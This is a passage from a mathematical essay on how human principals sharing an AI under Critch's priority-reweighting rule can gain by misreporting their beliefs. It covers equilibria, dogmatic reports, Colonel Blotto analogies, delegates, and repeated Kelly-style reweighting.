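$$\frac{x}{1-x}=\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.1/(x+0.1)}{0.9/(1.9-x)}=\frac{1.9-x}{x+0.1}.$$

Multiplying out leaves $3x=1.9$, so she should report 63%.

This report gives Alice 86% of the day on red and 29% on green. Her certainty equivalent rises from 0.722 to 0.774, a gain of 7%, while Bob's falls to 0.602. By her own beliefs, her average share drops slightly, from 82% to 81%, but she gains insurance. She gives up less than 4 percentage points on red, which she expects, and gets 19 more on green, where she would otherwise have had very little.

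The same algebra works for any pair of opposite beliefs. If Alice gives red a probability of $p$ and an honest Bob gives it $1-p$, her best report is $(1+p)/3$. Even if she is almost certain of red, she should never report more than two thirds.

Alice's best report always lies between her true belief and Bob's report, so it can be further from even odds than her belief. Suppose she thinks red is 60% likely and Bob reports 90%. If she reported honestly, she would get 40% of the day on red and 80% on green. Her share on red would be too small, so her best report is 74%. This overstates her confidence while still understating her disagreement with Bob. Honesty is her best response only if Bob's report matches her belief, in which case they have nothing to bet on.

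Many gamblers behave similarly for other reasons. They stake only a fraction of the amount Kelly's rule recommends, to reduce their risk or in case their beliefs are wrong. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* shows that this is equivalent to staking the full Kelly amount on a belief partway between one's own and the market's. Alice's report of 63% is halfway between her true belief of 90% and the 37% average of the two reports, so she acts like a gambler who stakes half the Kelly amount. She holds back because her own report moves the average. The paper finds no harm in selfish betting, but it assumes that bettors ignore their own effect on the price, which is reasonable in a large market but wrong for two partners.

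### When both misreport

Bob can work all this out too. Suppose Alice reports $x$ for red and Bob, in mirror image, reports $x$ for green. Their reports for each colour then add up to one, so each gets a share equal to the probability they reported. The formula for Alice's best response becomes

$$\frac{x}{1-x}=9\times\frac{1-x}{x},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\left(\frac{x}{1-x}\right)^2=9.$$

She reports odds of 3 to 1, the square root of her true odds of 9 to 1, so in equilibrium each partner claims to be 75% sure.

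There is no other equilibrium. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the odds on red that Alice and Bob report, and let $K$ be the sum of their reported probabilities for green divided by the sum for red. Alice's formula gives $X=9YK$ and Bob's gives $Y=XK/9$. Multiplying the two equations gives $K^2=1$, so the sums are equal, which is the mirror-image case.

In equilibrium each partner's certainty equivalent is 0.672, 7% less than if both were honest. Neither can fix this alone, because if Alice went back to reporting 90% while Bob kept understating, she would get only 0.648. A weaker version of the bet remains, whereas with the cake, mutual understatement eliminated it. Honest betting was worth 0.222 more to each partner than an even split, and in equilibrium they each keep 0.172 of that, or about 77%.

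The table repeats the calculation for partners with different degrees of confidence in opposite colours. The amounts are certainty equivalents, as fractions of a day.

| Each one's confidence | Both honest | Best lone report | Misreporter gets | Honest partner gets | Report if both misreport | Each then gets | Gain from betting that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.510 | 53% | 0.514 | 0.505 | 55% | 0.508 | 75% |
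| 75% | 0.570 | 58% | 0.592 | 0.531 | 63% | 0.553 | 75% |
| 90% | 0.722 | 63% | 0.774 | 0.602 | 75% | 0.672 | 77% |
| 99% | 0.946 | 66% | 0.972 | 0.718 | 91% | 0.888 | 87% |

When the disagreement is small, the partners report about half their true distance from even odds, which makes the bet half as large. A half-sized bet keeps three quarters of the benefit because each increase in a bet adds less than the one before. When the disagreement is very large, even the weakened bet gives each partner most of the day if the colour they expect comes up. A lone misreporter does the most harm to an honest partner in this case, lowering the honest partner's result from 0.946 to 0.718.

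A result about dividing goods limits how bad an equilibrium can be when there are more than two possible observations. *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents* (Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta, 2016) studies a mechanism called Trading Post, in which each participant spreads a budget over several goods and gets a fraction of each good proportional to what they spent on it. One motivation is sharing processors, memory and bandwidth. Alice and Bob's game is Trading Post with computing time after red and computing time after green as two different goods, and the starting weights as the budgets.

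Brânzei and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of valuations that includes these certainty equivalents, the geometric mean of the participants' values in any equilibrium is at least half the best possible. Each participant also gets at least their budget's share of what the whole supply is worth to them. Two equal partners therefore each get at least 0.5, which is what they would have had without betting. The best possible geometric mean is only 1.08 times Alice and Bob's, while the first guarantee allows it to be up to twice theirs. The Fisher market is a related mechanism that collects everyone's valuations and computes a market equilibrium from them. Brânzei and colleagues cite proofs by Chen and co-authors (2011, 2012) that participants in it can gain only a limited amount by misreporting.

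### Which misreports waste computing time

A policy is Pareto-optimal if a single ratio $R$ of Alice's starting weight to Bob's would produce it from their true beliefs. With the cake, a range of ratios could produce each division, but here only one can, because Alice's share divided by Bob's after $o$ must equal $R\times p_A(o)/p_B(o)$. Logarithmic utility therefore makes each pair of weights pick out one pair of expected utilities, which Critch suggested achieving by adjusting the principals' utilities slightly to get rid of ties.

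The AI actually gives Alice $(w_A/w_B)\times q_A(o)/q_B(o)$ times Bob's share. For the policy to pass, the ratio

$$\frac{q_A(o)/p_A(o)}{q_B(o)/p_B(o)}$$

must be the same for every observation. If Bob is honest, the bottom of this fraction is always one, so Alice's report must be a constant multiple of her true prior. Both add up to one, so the constant must be one as well, and she must be honest too. Any misreport by one side alone therefore breaks Pareto-optimality, however small it is.

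Alice's lone report of 63% would need two different values of $R$, 0.70 on red and 3.67 on green. Both partners would be better off if they told the truth and Alice had twice Bob's starting weight. She would get 0.803 instead of 0.774, and he would get 0.622 instead of 0.602. The equilibrium also fails, because it would need an $R$ of 1/3 on red and 3 on green.

A distortion common to both reports wastes no computing time, but it can leave one partner worse off and the other better off. Suppose a badly worded questionnaire leads both partners to triple their odds on red, so that Alice reports 96% and Bob 25%. The distortions cancel, and the AI follows the policy it would have followed if both had been honest and Alice had started with 30% of the total weight. Alice's certainty equivalent falls to 0.597 and Bob's rises to 0.819. By overstating her odds on red, Alice gave up nearly two thirds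 of her small stake on green in exchange for more priority on red, where she already had plenty.

### Bets without a fixed pot

The losses from mutual misreporting are small here because neither partner can win more than the whole day, but they can be far larger when the stakes have no limit. *Equilibrium in risk-sharing games* (Anthropelos and Kardaras, 2014) contains the closest published model, in which a few financial institutions share risks under a rule that would be efficient if they all reported their true beliefs. The institutions have exponential utility, which means their wealth doesn't affect their willingness to take a given bet.

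A participant's best response in this model is to divide the true probability of each event by one plus a fraction, which is the participant's own payoff in that event divided by the other side's total risk tolerance. As with the computing time, participants understate the events that pay them most. With two participants there is only one equilibrium, and it is never Pareto-optimal if they trade at all. False reports work even when the participants know each other's true beliefs, which Anthropelos and Kardaras allow, because everyone has agreed to apply the rule to whatever the others report.

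In one example, two equally risk-tolerant people bet on a normally distributed quantity. They agree about its spread, but one expects an average of $\beta$ and the other an average of $-\beta$. With honest reports, each person's certainty equivalent is $\beta^2/2$, which grows without limit as they disagree more. In equilibrium, each person's certainty equivalent is always below 1, so if $\beta$ is 4, each gets less than 1 instead of 8.

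Brown and Rogers analyse a similar market but let people misstate only the average they expect. Two equal traders then each report an average halfway between their true belief and the market price. By the paper's formulas, they keep three quarters of the gain however much they disagree, so the same two people would get 6 each. The difference arises because someone who can misreport the whole distribution can understate the extreme outcomes in which they would win most, and when both sides do this, the large payoffs disappear.

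Brown and Rogers derive an equilibrium, in which each false report is a best response to the others, although they call the set of reports Pareto-efficient. They prove that moving from honesty to this equilibrium never helps everyone and sometimes hurts everyone. But it can help some people. Anthropelos and Kardaras find that a participant who is almost indifferent to risk does better in equilibrium than under honesty, whatever the other side believes. Alice and Bob both lose because they are alike except in which colour they expect.

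### More than two partners

The incentive to misreport weakens as the number of principals grows, because each has less effect on the totals. *Large Market Games with Near Optimal Efficiency* (2015) proves that, for a class of utilities that includes the one used here, strategic play lowers efficiency by a factor of at most $e^{m/L}$, where $m$ is the number of goods and $L$ measures market size. This factor approaches one as the market grows.

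A modest increase is enough in the computing example. Suppose the AI serves an even number $N$ of principals with equal weights, half of whom are 90% sure of red and half 90% sure of green. If they all report $x$ for the colour they expect, each gets $2x/N$ of the day on that colour and $2(1-x)/N$ on the other. The best-response formula then gives

$$\frac{x}{1-x}=9\times\frac{1-2x/N}{1-2(1-x)/N}.$$

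Two principals would each report 75%, four would report 85%, and ten would report 88%. Compared with reporting honestly, ten principals would lose only about 0.1% of their certainty equivalents, while two would lose 7%.

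## A junior partner who stakes everything on one forecast

Equal partners understate their confidence because each already has plenty of priority on the colour they expect, so more would bring them little. A principal with a small starting weight never has that much priority. Suppose Alice has 1% of the total weight and Bob has 99%. If she doubles the probability she reports for some observation, her share of priority after it nearly doubles, whether she was reporting 10% or 40% before. Because each increase helps her almost as much as the last, she has little reason to spread her probability across several observations. She may do best with a dogmatic report, one that gives a single observation a probability of one or nearly one.

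### A reward in proportion to the forecast

Statisticians call rewards of this kind scoring rules. A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score that depends on her forecast and the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if no report gives her a higher expected score than her true belief does, and strictly proper if every other report gives her a lower one. A linear scoring rule gives a score proportional to the probability she reported for what happened, and Critch's rule assigns priority in the same way. *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) uses the linear rule as the standard example of a rule that is not proper.

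To see why, suppose a forecaster believes the first of two outcomes is 70% likely and reports a probability of $x$ for it. Her expected score is

$$0.7x+0.3(1-x)=0.3+0.4x,$$

which keeps rising until $x$ reaches one. Honesty earns her 0.58 and certainty earns her 0.7. Each percentage point is worth more on the first outcome than on the second, however many she has already put there.

The quadratic scoring rule, which is strictly proper, corrects this by adding a penalty for concentrated forecasts that is missing from Critch's rule. The score is twice the probability reported for the outcome that happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the reported probabilities. An honest report then scores 0.58 on average, and a report of certainty scores 0.4.

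Improper scoring rules can also rank forecasts wrongly when nobody is lying. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) warns that under such a rule, the highest or lowest of several competing forecasts may score best on average, even if another is closer to the truth.

### Which observation to be certain about

Alice's priority is useful to her only in comparison with Bob's. When her weight is small, her share of priority after observation $o$ is approximately

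$$\frac{w_A}{w_B}\times\frac{q_A(o)}{q_B(o)},$$

where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the two reports. She expects $o$ with probability $p_A(o)$, so each point of probability she puts there adds to her expected share in proportion to $p_A(o)/q_B(o)$. If she wants the largest expected share, she should put everything on the observation for which this ratio is highest. It needn't be the one she thinks likeliest.

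Suppose Alice believes the first observation is 70% likely and the second 30%, while Bob reports 80% and 20%. The ratio of her probability to his is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 for the first and 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 for the second. Because the second ratio is higher, she should claim to be certain of the second observation, even though she thinks it probably won't happen. The table gives the exact shares for a starting weight of 1%.

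| Alice's report for the two observations | Her share of priority after the first | After the second | Her expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 1.25% | 0% | 0.87% |
| 80% and 20%, copying Bob | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 70% and 30%, honest | 0.88% | 1.49% | 1.06% |
| 0% and 100% | 0% | 4.81% | 1.44% |

Certainty about the outcome Alice really expects is the worst of the four, because Bob already has so much priority there. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) treats both whether a person misreported and in which direction as things to find out. The direction is easy to get wrong here, because someone who knew that Alice exaggerates and toned down her report accordingly would still wrongly conclude that she thought the second observation more likely than the first.

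Alice does best by reporting full certainty as long as she has less than about 5.8% of the total weight. Above that, her own report noticeably raises the total she is competing against on the second observation. She would report 67% for that observation with 10% of the weight, and 43% with 20%.

These figures apply to a principal who cares about her expected share of priority. She would care about this if, for instance, the AI chose whose project to run by a lottery, with each principal's chance equal to their share. The figures also apply to a small principal who values a divisible resource in a particular way, as the section on risk tolerance shows.

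People can also gain from exaggerating when their influence doesn't depend on being right. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* models people who want the same thing from a public investment and disagree only about the odds. A planner combines their reported beliefs, so each person exaggerates to pull the result towards their own view. With two people, the combined belief in equilibrium is the median of their true beliefs and 50%. If they believe 60% and 70%, the planner acts on 60%. Reports are typically polarised whatever people believe. These people exaggerate to move a shared forecast, whereas Alice wants priority and may have to contradict her own forecast to get it.

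### Winning one event out of three

If the AI must give everything to one side, the side with less priority gets nothing. Suppose Alice starts with a weight of 0.3 and Bob with 0.7. The AI will observe one of three events and then give a whole day of computing time to one of their projects. Each values getting the day at 1 and not getting it at 0, so the AI gives it to whoever has more priority. Alice thinks the events are 50%, 30% and 20% likely. Bob thinks each has a one-third chance.

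If both are honest, Alice's priority weights are 0.15, 0.09 and 0.06. Bob has 0.7/3 = 0.233 on every event, so he always gets the computer and Alice gets nothing. To win the first event, she must report a probability $x$ for it that satisfies

$$0.3x>0.233,$$

which means more than 78%. She can't win two events, because she would need more than 78% for each. Her best response is therefore to report more than 78% for the first event, which gives her a 50% chance of the day by her true beliefs. Bob's chance falls from 100% to 67% by his.

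To test for Pareto-optimality, we again look for a single ratio $R$ of Alice's starting weight to Bob's that fits who gets the day after each event. Alice's true probability for the first event is 1.5 times Bob's, and she gets the day, so $1.5R\ge1$ and $R$ is at least 2/3. Her true probabilities for the other two events are 0.9 and 0.6 times Bob's, and he gets the day after both. The stricter limit is $0.9R\le1$, so $R$ is at most 10/9. Any ratio from 2/3 to 10/9 works, so the policy is Pareto-optimal. It in effect gives Alice between 40% and 53% of the starting weight instead of 30%.

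Nothing is wasted, but Bob gets nothing in return for the event he loses, because Alice has given up priority only on the second and third events, which she would have lost anyway. Critch and Russell suggest that stating the bets inside such a contract explicitly could make contracts more attractive to both sides. Here, this would show Bob that he was giving up a third of his chances without getting anything in return.

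Alice got nothing when she reported honestly, so her proportional gain from misreporting is not finite. The incentive ratio is the largest factor by which one participant can raise their utility by misreporting while the others are honest, and here it has no upper limit. When Alice and Bob had equal weights and divided the computing time, her best misreport gained her only 7% if Bob was honest. The next table shows what she wins with other starting weights if Bob stays honest.

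| Alice's starting weight | Events she wins if honest | Events she can win by misreporting | Her chance of the day: honest, then misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | None | None | 0, 0 |
| 25% to 40% | None | First | 0, 50% |
| 40% to 50% | First | First and second | 50%, 80% |
| 50% to 53% | First | All | 50%, 100% |
| 53% to 62.5% | First and second | All | 80%, 100% |
| Above 62.5% | All | All | 100%, 100% |

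With less than 25% of the weight, Alice can't win an event even if she is certain of it. This threshold falls as the number of possible events rises, because Bob has to divide his priority among more of them. If he considered ten events equally likely, Alice could win one with just over 9% of the weight.

*Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!*, an essay on Critch's theorem, describes tipping points of this kind. A coalition member who cared only about their own interests would ignore small bets that could never change a decision, and would seek out or avoid bets that could move them across a threshold. Critch's weights follow the Bayesian formula regardless of thresholds. The essay concludes that members who bet this way are betting for the good of the coalition, since the bets need not make sense for each member individually.

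The misreport avoided waste only because Bob considered the three events equally likely, so the event Alice thought most likely also had the highest ratio of her probability to his. Suppose instead that she has 35% of the weight and believes the events are 55%, 20% and 25% likely, while Bob honestly reports 50%, 30% and 20%. As before, an honest report never gets her the day. Her best option is to report more than 93% for the first event, which gets her the day when that event occurs. But the third event has a higher ratio of her probability to Bob's, since 0.25/0.2 is more than 0.55/0.5. Both would prefer a policy that gives her the day whenever the third event occurs and, with a 57% chance, when the first does. Her chance of getting the day would rise from 55% to 56.4% by her beliefs, and Bob's would rise from 50% to 51.5% by his.

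### Colonel Blotto and the weaker side

So far Bob has reported honestly. If he can misreport too, his contest with Alice resembles a Colonel Blotto game, in which two commanders each divide a fixed force among several battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. Here the events are the battlefields and priority is the force. The mathematician Émile Borel studied such games in 1921.

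The three-event case has no pure equilibrium, because either Alice or Bob always wants to change their report. Whatever Alice reports, Bob can beat her on every event, since he needs only slightly more than her total of 0.3 and has 0.7. For example, if she claims to be certain of the first event, he can report 45% for it and win all three. But whatever Bob reports, his priority on at least one event is no more than a third of 0.7, or about 0.233, so Alice can win that event with her 0.3.

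*Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) explains that good play in Blotto games generally has to be random, since one side's gain is the other's loss. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (2024) credits Brian Roberson with solving the game exactly in 2006 for two players and several equally valuable battlefields. According to *The Asymmetric Colonel Blotto Game* (2017), Roberson also found what each side can expect to win for every combination of forces.

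The weaker side's strategy is easiest to see in the General Lotto game, a relaxed version in which each player must keep to their budget only on average. Suppose there are many equally valuable battlefields, and Alice has a force of 0.3 and Bob 0.7. Bob draws the force he sends to each battlefield uniformly between zero and twice his average. Alice sends nothing to a battlefield with probability 4/7 and otherwise draws her force as Bob does. On average she therefore uses 3/7 as much as he does, which matches her budget.

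Neither player can do better by changing strategy. Alice's chance of winning a battlefield is proportional to the force she sends there, up to Bob's maximum, so she gains nothing by moving troops between battlefields. She leaves four battlefields in seven empty, and Bob wins those if he sends any force at all. His chance of winning each of the others also rises in proportion to what he sends. Alice, the weaker player, abandons most battlefields, keeps her choice secret, and fights for the rest on equal terms, which wins her 3/14 of the total, or 21%. A junior partner in this position would still make lopsided reports, but would choose at random which forecasts to exaggerate.

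*An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (2024) explains that General Lotto solutions carry over to Colonel Blotto if the players can arrange their random forces so that they add up to the budget every time. With three events Alice can't do this, because Bob's largest force on one event would be 0.467, more than she has in total. *Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games* (2019) proves that with three battlefields, a player with more than twice the opponent's budget can secure at least half the total value. Bob can do this by putting more than 0.3 on each of two events. With two battlefields, the weaker player never comes out ahead, even if she knows more about what the battlefields are worth.

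*An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* finds that concentrating forces on too few battlefields is never good in its variant, which has two equally strong players and different rules for ties. No general solution is known for forces that come in whole units, as they would if principals had to report whole percentages. *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (2025) studies that problem for a stronger and a weaker player.

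Secrecy doesn't always help, either. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* mentions a model from 2020 in which the weaker player can openly commit forces to one battlefield before the stronger player decides whether to fight for it. A dogmatic report that Bob can see is such a commitment. It would fail in the three-event case because Bob can win the first event and still take the other two unopposed. It has a better chance if Bob needs his priority elsewhere, for instance against other principals.

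The analogy is imperfect because commanders in the standard game agree on what each battlefield is worth, while Alice and Bob each value an event by how likely they think it is. Their interests are therefore not completely opposed, and competing through their reports can leave both worse off than bargaining would.

### How risk tolerance sets the report

A winner-takes-all decision rewards extreme reports, but many resources are divisible, and then the best report depends on how much risk a principal will accept. Let Alice's utility from a share $s$ of the computing time be

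$$\frac{s^{1-g}}{1-g},$$

where a higher $g$ means more aversion to risk. Economists call this constant relative risk aversion, because her attitude to gambling a given fraction of her share doesn't depend on how large the share is. At $g=1$ the logarithm takes the place of the formula. The coin toss between 10% and 90% of the day, which was worth a certain 30% with the logarithm, is worth 18% at $g=2$ and 40% at $g=1/2$.

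With a small starting weight Alice gets very little, so Bob's share stays close to the whole day and the value of a minute to him hardly changes. The AI balances the two projects as before and gives her a share of

$$s_A(o)\approx\left(\frac{w_Aq_A(o)}{w_Bq_B(o)}\right)^{1/g}.$$

Substituting this share into her utility shows that an extra point of reported probability on $o$ is worth an amount proportional to

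$$p_A(o)\;q_A(o)^{(1-2g)/g}\;q_B(o)^{-(1-g)/g}.$$

If $g$ is above 1/2, this value falls as she reports more, so she should spread her probability until the value is equal everywhere. Her best report is therefore

$$q_A(o)\ \propto\ p_A(o)^{g/(2g-1)}\;q_B(o)^{(g-1)/(2g-1)}.$$

If Bob reports even odds, the last factor is the same for every observation and drops out, leaving $p_A(o)^{g/(2g-1)}$. At $g=1/2$, her share is proportional to the square of her relative priority, and her utility is proportional to the square root of her share. The square and the square root cancel, so she is back to the linear scoring rule, where each extra point she reports is worth the same. Below 1/2, each extra point is worth more than the one before.

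| Alice's risk aversion, $g$ | Her report if she believes 60% and Bob reports 50% | Her report if she believes 70% and Bob reports 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 74% |
| 1 | 60% | 70% |
| 0.75 | 65% | 64% |
| 0.6 | 77% | 44% |
| 0.55 | 90% | 17% |
| 0.5 or below | 100% | 0% |

A cautious junior partner moves its report towards Bob's, and a bold one moves its report away. Caution has a limited effect, since a partner who believes 60% never reports less than 55% when Bob reports even odds, however large $g$ becomes. The effect of boldness grows quickly, and lowering $g$ from 0.75 to 0.5 turns a mild opinion into a claim of certainty.

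If Alice has logarithmic utility, she reports honestly whatever Bob reports. Her utility turns a linear reward into the logarithmic scoring rule, which is strictly proper. An improper rule thus becomes proper for a person with the right attitude to risk. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) discusses the opposite problem, in which a rule that is proper for people who ignore risk stops being proper for people who dislike it. In its example, a risk-averse analyst is wary of the truthful report because it might pay very little. Predicting how principals will misreport therefore requires knowing their attitude to risk as well as their beliefs.

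A very bold principal can do best by staking everything on an observation she thinks less likely than Bob does, rather than the one where her forecast most exceeds his. At $g=1/3$, Alice's utility rises with the square of her relative priority, so her expected utility from staking everything on an observation is proportional to her probability for it divided by the square of Bob's reported probability. If she believes 60% and 40% while Bob reports 58% and 42%, she should therefore stake everything on the second observation. As $g$ approaches zero, the AI gives nearly everything to whoever has more priority, as in the three-event case.

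All the misreports in this table waste computing time, for the same reason as between equal partners. For example, when $g=1/2$, Alice believes 60% and Bob honestly reports even odds, claiming certainty raises Alice's expected utility by 15% compared with honesty. Bob could give her the same benefit by raising her starting weight by about 15% in return for an honest report. Bob would expect to give up about 31% less computing time this way than he would lose to her lie.

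### Delegates who believe it

An AI that could detect insincerity would seem to rule all of this out, but it would need more than the reports themselves to do so. *Identification of misreported beliefs* points out that people often misreport even when paid to tell the truth, and that supporters of rival parties who report very different beliefs may really disagree or may only be exaggerating.

Even if the AI has a perfect lie detector, Alice can send a delegate, Dora, in her place in the three-event case. Dora wants Alice's project to run and is truly certain that the first event will happen. She says so, the AI finds her sincere, and it follows exactly the policy that Alice's lie would have produced. Dora would have no wish to lie even without the detector, because she is certain of the first event and so loses nothing by putting all her priority on it.

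For milder exaggerations, the lie detector makes delegates more useful. At $g=0.75$, if Alice believes 60% and Bob reports even odds, she wants to report 65%. She could send a delegate who believes 65%, but if he had the same attitude to risk and were free to lie, he would exaggerate further and report 72%. The lie detector would make him report the 65% that Alice wants.

The AI could judge the principal instead of the delegate, but then it has to find out what Alice believed when she chose Dora. A related difficulty affects a proposal for competing AI systems. *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf doesn't always require good priors* describes a case where the sun will turn either green or blue and people disagree about which. An AI that doesn't know its user's opinion can copy the market. If 60% of the solar panels people buy absorb green light, it spends 60% of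 the user's panel budget on green ones, and the user's share of the energy is the same in either future. Similarly, when Alice copies Bob's report, she keeps 1% of the priority whatever happens. The post extends the idea to matching a rival AI's prior, so that the user keeps pace with the rival in every future.

But the rival could choose the prior that others will copy. It could pass its resources to a successor designed to believe a convenient claim, such as one implying that the successor would win a conflict. An AI that matched the successor's prior would expect defeat and might accept a bad deal. The AI could avoid this by matching the original rival's prior, unless the rival had hidden that prior and acted as though it had always held the successor's beliefs. The AI would then have to examine whatever process produced the rival. Checking Dora leads to the same regress, and with an organisation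 it is unclear where to stop. A company that appoints an unusually optimistic director hasn't lied, and it may have no single true prior to compare with the director's.

Delegates with extreme beliefs also create problems. If Dora has the authority to make side deals, Bob can buy all Alice's claims after the second and third events for almost nothing, because Dora thinks those events impossible. She would also be a poor investigator. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) analyses a principal who chooses an expert based on the expert's prior. The expert then decides whether to pay to learn the facts before choosing a policy. The most uncertain expert is willing to pay the most for information, so no other expert serves the principal better than one who thinks both possibilities equally likely. Alice therefore wants a delegate who is certain about what the AI will observe, has an open mind about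 what to do next, and has no authority to make side deals.

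## An agent that reweights its principals many times

A shared AI that runs for a long time changes its principals' priority weights after every observation. One false report therefore affects a principal's weight repeatedly, and a lie that helps the principal in a single round can seriously harm them over fifty rounds.

### A robot on a frozen lake

In their 2018 NeurIPS paper, Desai, Critch and Russell built a small agent that follows Critch's rule and ran it in FrozenLake, a standard test environment that consists of a grid of squares with a goal to reach. They gave the agent two goals, one for each principal. The principals also disagree about the ice. Principal 1 believes that every move works as intended, while Principal 2 believes that a move fails with probability 0.2 and leaves the agent on a neighbouring square it didn't choose. The agent always knows which square it is on, so it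 only has to learn which principal is right about the ice.

The researchers computed one policy with point-based value iteration, a method that finds good actions for a sample of the beliefs an agent might have. Their sample contained 331 beliefs. They then ran the same policy in two worlds, one with firm ice and one with slippery ice.

On firm ice the agent first headed for goal 2, in the top right corner. After eight successful moves in a row, it turned and went to goal 1. Principal 1 had given each success a probability of 1 and Principal 2 had given it 0.8, so each success multiplied Principal 1's weight relative to Principal 2's by 1.25, and eight successes multiplied it by about 6. On slippery ice the first move failed. Principal 1 had given failure a probability of zero, so Principal 1's weight dropped to zero and the agent headed for goal 2.

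The researchers also examined each run from the loser's side, because a principal who expects nothing more from the agent may want to stop cooperating. From each position on the route, they simulated 100 continuations under the losing principal's beliefs about the world. On firm ice, Principal 2 would have kept expecting the agent to reach goal 2 until it turned away. On slippery ice, Principal 1 would have stopped expecting anything from the agent after one move. Critch and Russell had already noted that such a contract depends on the principals' willingness to honour it after they have lost their bets. They left the case of principals who keep some control over the AI to future work.

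The demonstration uses one small grid, and one NeurIPS reviewer complained that it had very few states. It also assumes honest priors. The researchers gave the agent both priors themselves, so neither principal could lie. No later version of the agent appears to drop this assumption. Critch told Filan in 2020 that the paper had attracted isolated researchers but not much follow-up work. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) studies a neighbouring problem, in which people who give forecasts may have a private interest in the result, such as a bribe. But it rewards them with payments rather than with influence, as Critch's rule does.

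In the frozen lake example, Principal 1 might secretly agree that moves fail 20% of the time but make a dogmatic report that they never fail, only to gain priority. The chance of eight successes in a row would then be $0.8^8$, or 17%. Principal 1's relative weight would become 6 times as large if all eight moves succeeded, and zero if any failed. On average it wouldn't change, since 17% of 6 is about 1. The same is true of any report by a principal who privately agrees with the rival, so a principal can raise their relative weight on average only if the two really disagree.

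### Fifty rounds of red and green

Suppose Alice believes that each observation has a 70% chance of being red, whatever came before, and Bob reports 50%. If Alice reports a probability of $q$ for red in every round, each red observation multiplies her weight relative to Bob's by $q/0.5$, and each green one multiplies it by $(1-q)/0.5$. By her own beliefs, the average factor per round is

$$0.7\times 2q+0.3\times 2(1-q)=0.6+0.8q.$$

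This is 1.16 if she is honest, 1.32 if she reports 90%, and 1.4 if she claims to be certain. As with the linear scoring rule, reporting more confidence always looks better on average, and the advantage compounds with each reweighting.

In a typical run of fifty rounds, though, Alice sees about 35 reds and 15 greens. Honest reports then multiply her relative weight by $1.4^{35}\times0.6^{15}$, or about 61, while reports of 90% multiply it by $1.8^{35}\times0.2^{15}$, or about 0.03.

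| Alice's report for red | Average factor per round | Average factor over 50 rounds | Factor after 35 reds and 15 greens | Chance that her relative weight has grown after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (honest) | 1.16 | 1,671 | 61 | 92% |
| 90% | 1.32 | 1.07 million | 0.03 | 33% |
| 100% | 1.4 | 20 million | 0 | 1 in 56 million |

If Alice claims certainty, the first green observation reduces her weight to zero, where it stays because every later update only multiplies it. The chance that her weight is still above zero after ten rounds is $0.7^{10}$, or 2.8%.

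### Typical growth and relative entropy

Relative entropy, also known as Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how badly a forecast $q$ fits the true probabilities $p$:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_o p(o)\ln\frac{p(o)}{q(o)}.$$

It is zero if the forecast is exactly right and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the forecast gives zero probability to something that can happen.

Over many rounds, the proportion of reds settles near its true probability. The logarithm of Alice's relative weight therefore grows at an average rate per round of

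$$\sum_o p(o)\ln\frac{q(o)}{r(o)}=D(p\,\|\,r)-D(p\,\|\,q),$$

where $r$ is Bob's report. This is Bob's error minus hers. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, derive the same formula for the relative wealth of two investors who each follow a fixed rule.

If the true chance of red is 70%, Bob's error is 0.082. If Alice is honest, her error is zero and her weight relative to Bob's typically grows by 8.6% per round (a factor of $e^{0.082}$). If she reports 90%, her error is 0.154 and her relative weight typically shrinks by 6.9% per round. She could exaggerate to as much as about 86% and still gain on Bob in the long run, but more slowly than if she were honest.

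The average result differs from the typical one because the weights multiply. If Alice reports 90%, a red followed by a green leaves her with 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 of the relative weight she had, compared with 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84 if she reports honestly. A few very lucky histories make up for this loss in the average. When she reports 90% for fifty rounds, histories with at least 45 reds account for 97% of her average relative weight, and their combined probability is about 1 in 1,400.

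### Kelly betting and the ceiling on priority

Alice is in the same position as a gambler who can bet on red at even odds in every round. Staking a fraction $f$ of the gambler's wealth multiplies it by $1+f$ after a win and by $1-f$ after a loss, so reporting $q$ is equivalent to staking $2q-1$. If Alice honestly reports 70%, she stakes 40% of her wealth. If she reports 90%, she stakes 80%, and if she claims certainty, she stakes everything. The Kelly stake for a 70% chance at even odds is 40%, so the honest report is the Kelly bet.

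*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* points out that staking everything on each favourable gamble maximises expected profit, but that the probability of bankruptcy approaches one as the gambles continue. In the long run, a Kelly bettor almost surely ends up richer than an otherwise identical bettor who uses any other strategy.

That won't persuade someone who really cares about the average. If the rounds are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages, so the report that maximises Alice's average relative weight in one round also maximises it over fifty. The same argument applies to the junior partners in the previous section whose attitude to risk didn't depend on the size of their share. As long as such a partner's share stays small, her utility depends on a power of her relative weight (or on its logarithm), so her best report is the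 same however many rounds there are.

This eventually changes because nobody can have more than 100% of the priority. A relative weight of 20 million gives Alice hardly any more priority than a relative weight of 100. The next table shows her expected share of priority, calculated from her own beliefs, if she starts with 1% of the total weight.

| Number of rounds | Honest (70%) | Reports 90% | Claims certainty |
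|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 6.8% | 2.6% |
| 50 | 45% | 13% | Almost 0 |

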